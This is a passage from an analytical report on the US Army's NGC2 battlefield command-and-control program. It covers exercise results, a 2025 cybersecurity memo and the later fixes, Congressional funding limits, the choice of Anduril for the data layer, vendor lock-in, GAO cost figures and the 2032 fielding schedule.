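Drones are a more serious gap, because much of the case for NGC2 is that it can send what a drone sees to whoever can act on it. Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M attack drone was on the network (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026), but the soldiers interviewed said either that the drone they tested had no connection or that they didn't know. The reporter interviewed only a handful of drone users, so other units may have had working links. Still, an operator who doesn't know whether his video reaches the shared map can't rely on it to warn anyone.

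(The drones had problems of their own. The Bolt-M overheated when it hovered, and ridges and jamming disrupted the video. Those faults belong to the drones and their radios, and they would have happened with any command system.)

Ellis gave the only public performance figures for PC-C6 at a conference in August, as reported in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. He said the division processed each target in under four minutes, "a pretty aggressive timeline for us". He did not say how long the division took previously, or which steps the four minutes covered.

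Ellis also cited a 60 percent increase in the volume of fires, but the figure is hard to interpret. The article attributes it to the leader of a command post who used NGC2, yet Ellis spoke of the fires this man "had coming at him", which sounds more like an enemy commander. Ellis said the leader did not know the reason for the increase, though Ellis credited better targeting and use of data. But Fort Irwin usually hosts one brigade at a time, and a division brings more guns. If the leader was comparing PC-C6 with an ordinary rotation, the extra artillery might explain much of the increase.

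### "Ready to scale" and "ready, but not done"

On July 29, the last day of the exercise, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. Ellis told DefenseScoop that it was "ready, but not done" and called it "functional but not optimized" in the Army's announcement, *Army leaders* (2026).

These statements can be reconciled because they are about different things. Joe Welch, who by then was in charge of buying the Army's command-and-control systems, said that the four-layer design would go to other units but that particular applications and pieces of hardware might not. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said more bluntly that the Army would "walk away" from whatever did not perform as advertised, but neither he nor Welch named a product.

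Welch also said that it was easier to supply data and applications to higher headquarters than radios and field computers to small units. Most of the problems in the desert were with the equipment that small units carry. The Army's first new recipient is a corps headquarters, where the system is likely to have fewer problems. "Ready to scale" is therefore a fair description of the shared data and applications at that level, but Ellis's phrase better describes what a tank crew would receive.

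The timing is harder to defend, because the Army announced its conclusion before its testers had finished. The Test and Evaluation Command had evaluators in the field who collected soldiers' comments and matched them with software logs to find out why something had failed. When DefenseScoop later asked what PC-C6 had shown about NGC2's capabilities and limits, the command said the Army was still working on the results.

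### A fair comparison with the old systems

The exercises showed that the parts connect, that soldiers can run the network, and that a division can fight with it for nine days in severe heat, though with the faults described above. They did not show whether the division fought better than it would have with the old equipment, because PC-C6 included no comparison. Ellis had told The Washington Times in December that he would not take the legacy systems to the desert. That decision made PC-C6 a stricter test of whether the division could rely on NGC2, but it also ruled out comparing the two.

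In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026), Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the division said the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved and how that improved commanders' ability to coordinate. The Army can measure data speed from logs. To measure the effect on coordination, it could give two similar brigades equal training, one on NGC2 and one on the older systems, and send them against the same opposing force. It could then compare how long each took to strike a target, how many mistakes each made, and how often each lost its network.

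No public result comes from a test like this. The closest is Ivy Sting 1, where crews with AXS fired alongside crews with AFATDS. An artillery lieutenant said the new system was easier to troubleshoot and had clearer maps, but noted that his unit was still early in its experiments. The Army did not publish the crews' times. Any difference in speed could have come from the radios as well as the software, because the AFATDS crews also used older communications equipment.

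## Is the system secure, affordable and open to other suppliers?

On September 5, 2025, nine days before the first Ivy Sting exercise, Gabriele Chiulli wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". Chiulli worked for the Army's chief information officer and was the prototype's authorizing official, the person who judges whether a system is safe enough to run. He was concerned that an enemy could get into the platform and stay there unnoticed.

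Journalists had the memo within a month. The Reuters account in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* describes three main problems:

- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so an investigator could not find out what a spy or a careless soldier had taken.
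- Outside companies' applications ran on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that someone still had to assess.

Some of those 200 may have been harmless, but nobody had checked. The open access is more serious in NGC2 than it would have been in the systems it replaces. Intelligence, logistics and fires each had their own computers, so someone who broke into one mostly got that system's data. In a shared data layer without access rules, an intruder can reach the data from all of them.

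*Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The word "Resolves" in the title is stronger than the Army's own account. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had quickly helped the program office and the vendor to "put mitigations in place". A mitigation reduces a risk but may leave the flaw in the software.

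Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", which is plausible because Chiulli wrote it seven weeks after the award and the software was changing fast. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may be true, but it does not answer the memo, because access rules and logs have to work across the whole system.

### Security practice in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Army described a very different security process. Joe Welch, who oversees the program, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning the software while it runs, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defenses alongside the exercises. Ellis argued that it "would take forever" to build everything first, then take it apart for security checks.

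He is probably right, and the new routine directly addresses the unassessed applications. But Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo. It seems more likely that the Army tightened its rules after he wrote it.

To secure open access to data, the Army is adopting attribute-based access control, as Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, its senior staff officer for networks, explained in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Software checks facts about the user and the data, such as clearance or unit, before opening a file. A supply clerk could then see fuel levels without seeing the source of an intelligence report.

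Lt. Col. Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division said that during recent testing, the monitoring tools detected unusual behavior from an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. This is progress, because in September 2025 the Army could not see what users were doing. Rangel did not say whether an attacker had compromised the application or it was a false alarm. In a fight, a false alarm would leave soldiers without the application.

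### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that an Army official found serious flaws, because reporters saw his memo. They must rely on officials and companies for claims about the repairs. The Army has good reason to keep the details of the weaknesses secret, but it could still publish a general assessment, as the Pentagon's independent testing office did for WIN-T Increment 2, an earlier Army network. Fortune (2016) reported that the office publicly warned that the network was still vulnerable and could put connected systems at risk, without disclosing specific flaws. For NGC2, the Army could similarly say whether each of Chiulli's findings has been resolved and who checked.

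Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 withheld 50 percent of the program's money until the Army supplied more information. The law, signed on December 18, 2025 and reproduced in part in Legisletter's *S. 1071*, requires the Army to explain how new programs will use encryption certified by the National Security Agency. The Army must also present plans for "a formal operational test and evaluation" before it gives new capabilities to units for anything other than experiments.

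Brig. Gen. Chaney had said NGC2 would skip that kind of test. However, the law requires only plans, and the Army's announcements describe "validation" at its exercises. The House Rules Committee's *Limitation on availability of funds for the Next Generation Command and Control*, an earlier House text, also called for a cost and capability assessment of current and proposed systems. Such an assessment could provide some of the comparison with the old equipment that the exercises left out.

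Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in a U.S. Army statement after PC-C6 that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". His argument supports giving soldiers an imperfect system early, but it doesn't justify making the public wait to learn whether the access controls work.

### From two prototypes to one data layer

In September 2025 the Army gave Lockheed Martin, one of the country's largest traditional defense contractors, $26 million for a second prototype alongside Anduril's. Lockheed had up to 16 months to build a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, using the radios and computers the division already had from C2 Fix. "This isn't the end of competition, this is the beginning," Welch said in the U.S. Army announcement.

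Nine months later the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. It has since signed larger contracts:

| Date | Supplier | What the Army bought | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Lockheed Martin | Prototype data layer for the 25th Infantry Division | $26 million |
| March 2026 | Anduril | Ten-year agreement through which the Army can order Anduril's products | Up to $20 billion |
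| June 2026 | Anduril, with Palantir and Raft | Common data layer | Not announced |
| September 30, 2026 | Anduril | Expansion of the data layer, first to I Corps | $162.8 million for the base period, up to $1.8 billion over five years |
| October 2026 | Nine companies | Applications, for one year | $93.6 million |

The $20 billion is a ceiling on what the Army may order. Pomerleau (2026), in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, explains that the agreement combines separate contracts into one, from which the Army can choose software and hardware. The June decision came under this agreement, and the September contract pays for the same data layer, so the $1.8 billion probably counts toward the ceiling. The September contract's base period accounts for only about 9 percent of its maximum value.

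The U.S. Army did not compare Anduril and Lockheed under equal conditions. Lockheed had about a quarter of Anduril's original $99.6 million, a narrower job and older hardware, and it worked with a light infantry division that fights very differently from the 4th. Results from the two divisions therefore could not show which data layer would have done better in the same setting. The Army said ten months of feedback and data had informed its decision, but its announcement included no scores or criteria. It also made the choice a month before the division-scale test at PC-C6.

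Officials and both companies had described the two efforts as complementary, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). If so, the Army picked its long-term supplier without a direct competition, which a former acquisition official had worried about in spring 2025.

Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division, where it adapts applications and hardware to the unit, but it now has to help install Anduril's data layer. Lockheed said it would keep "an integral role", while DefenseScoop described the company as sidelined. Lockheed Martin's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* lists Raft and Rune among its partners, and both did better. Raft's tools are now in the common data layer, and Rune won one of the October application contracts.

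The Army has a good argument for a single data layer. Two divisions with different ones would need someone to translate between them, which is the problem NGC2 exists to remove. Welch told The Washington Times (2025) that he wanted to avoid "vendor lock", in which one company becomes the only possible supplier, but he added, "We're not going to have multiple versions of NGC2 out there." It is difficult to have both, because once there is only one version, the Army no longer has a second supplier at work that could take over.

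### Swapping an application, replacing the data layer

Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's system. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes the company's argument that a common data layer lets the Army add a sensor, application or weapon without rebuilding the underlying system.

The October contracts support this for applications. The nine companies are AIR, Air Space Intelligence Federal, General Dynamics Mission Systems, Immersive Wisdom, LMI, Mente Systems, Onebrief, Rune Technologies and Stilman Advanced Strategies. None of them built the data layer. Their products will run on software from Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). If the Army replaces one company's planning tool, the data stays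 where it is and the new tool can read the same records. The Army would mostly have to pay for new licenses and retrain its soldiers.

Replacing the data layer would be much harder. Engineers would have to rewrite or retest the translators for every sensor and weapon, the software on every field computer, the access rules, and each application's connection to the data. In Defense Daily's *Army Picks Anduril For NGC2’s Common Data Baseline*, Anduril accurately called its product "the software foundation on which the Army will scale NGC2."

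The 25th Infantry Division gives a rough idea of the effort needed to replace a data layer. In June, Zach Kramer of Anduril said the company had started to install its own there and hoped to finish by the end of the year, "if not sooner". So a replacement is possible, and half a year is not terribly long. But this was one division with a prototype less than a year old. By 2032 the Army wants the system in 11 divisions and four corps, and a rival would have to replace Anduril's software in all of them while they stayed ready to fight.

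How open the system is to other suppliers depends largely on who owns the translators that connect products to the data layer. Other companies can write their own with Anduril's published guides and software kit. This makes the system more open, but Anduril controls the format and could change it. Anduril also sells drones and field computers that plug into the data layer, so it has a commercial reason to make its own products connect best. The Army's June announcement contains no terms on who owns the translators or what the Army could hand to a company that replaced Anduril.

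A pending bill might help a little. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would make "government-purpose rights" the default, Defense Daily reports. These rights generally let the government share a contractor's software and technical data with other companies that work for it. The committee says the change would shift the burden of proof to contractors, who would have to justify any restrictions. But the provision covers noncommercial products, and the Army has sought commercial technology for NGC2. If Lattice and Foundry count as commercial, the new default may not apply to them.

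Companies that dislike the arrangement also have a reason to keep quiet. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, told vendors that criticizing competitors or current solutions on Capitol Hill was "a non-starter", according to Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*. He asked them to bring concerns to the Army instead, saying that mixed messages create doubt in Congress and slow the work. Losing bidders have a motive to exaggerate, but they are also among the few people outside the program who understand it well enough to spot a problem, and Congress decides whether to fund it.

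### What NGC2 costs

The fullest public account of the cost is the August 2026 audit by GAO. Its staff went through the Army's budget documents for fiscal 2026, which ended that September, and sorted the requested money by layer. The shares in the last column follow from GAO's figures:

| Layer | Request, in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 215 | 6.5% |
| Data | 140 | 4.2% |
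| Infrastructure | 1,211 | 36.6% |
| Transport | 1,742 | 52.7% |
| Total | 3,308 | 100% |

Applications and data together come to $355 million, or about 11 percent. The rest goes to infrastructure and transport, which include the field computers and radios. The Army could therefore get an excellent price on the data layer and still find NGC2 unaffordable. (Anduril's share of the money may be larger than the data line suggests, since it also makes field computers.)

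Equipping a division costs far more than the original agreement was worth. The Army paid Anduril's team $99.6 million for the prototype, but officials told GAO that all four layers for the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion, including hardware, software and licenses. At that price, 11 similar divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps or upkeep. This total is only illustrative, because officials expect an armored division to cost more than an airborne one, and some divisions already own usable equipment from C2 Fix.

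GAO reports that Army budget staff found more than $11 billion in planned future funding that could move to NGC2. The match with the illustration is a coincidence, and the money has not been set aside for those divisions. The finding suggests that the Army expects to pay for much of NGC2 with money it had planned to spend on other things.

For fiscal 2027 the Army requested nearly $4 billion, about 20 percent more than GAO's figure of $3.3 billion. Obadal had described growth of that size to vendors. *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports $904 million for research, development and scaling, which is probably one part of the larger request.

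Obadal also said the Army was merging budget lines, cutting their number by about 30 percent for fiscal 2026 and another 35 percent for fiscal 2027. Separate lines for radios and satellite links each attract defenders, and Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, complained that this takes away the Army's flexibility. Having fewer lines lets the Army move money quickly to whatever works, but it will also make it harder for lawmakers to see which part of NGC2 has become more expensive.

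### The 2032 goal

The Army's tentative goal is to put all four layers in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had schedules only through fiscal 2027 and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost, although individual programs within NGC2 would have their own estimates. Officials wanted to finish the prototypes first so that they could base the overall estimate on experience. GAO responded that successful companies make a rough estimate early and revise it.

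GAO recommended a schedule that names the units for each year, and a preliminary life-cycle cost estimate in time for the fiscal 2028 budget request. The Pentagon agreed to both and said the Army had already done much of the work, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. The Pentagon said a schedule now lists units by year and is "no longer a limiting factor", while the Army's cost office was still validating the estimate. The schedule is based on the assumption that NGC2 "remains fully resourced", which is the assumption that most needs testing.

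The schedule is tight even if the Army gets the money. In February 2026, officials gave GAO a cost estimate of "over several billion dollars" a year, assuming two new units are equipped annually. At that rate, the Army would equip 12 units from October 2026 to September 2032. It has already equipped the 4th Infantry Division and has 14 units left, so it would have to go slightly faster to finish by then. It plans to do so at first, equipping I Corps and the 7th Infantry Division in fiscal 2027 and continuing work on the 25th.

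Lawrence reports that III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, started to receive NGC2's "basic layers" in September 2026 and was the first unit to replace an older network with the new one through a consolidated process. The basic layers are probably transport and infrastructure, which the Army is installing under a separate 30-month plan for replacing old equipment. If so, the corps will still need the data and application layers before it counts toward the 2032 goal.

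I Corps, based in Washington state, planned to start with the applications in September and receive hardware over the following months. It commands four divisions across the Pacific, and its units can be thousands of miles apart, so it will depend more on long-distance links than the 4th Infantry Division did in Colorado or the Mojave. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, told reporters in October that finishing by the end of fiscal 2027, as hoped, would depend on resources, which he said were outside his job. The Senate had not yet passed the annual defense bill.

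The new units will also have less time to learn. The 4th Infantry Division had most of a year of exercises, with the vendors' engineers nearby for much of it. Welch said in August that the Army could not ask later units to give up their readiness for that much training. He was confident they could manage, but said it would take "a different viewpoint on the whole thing".
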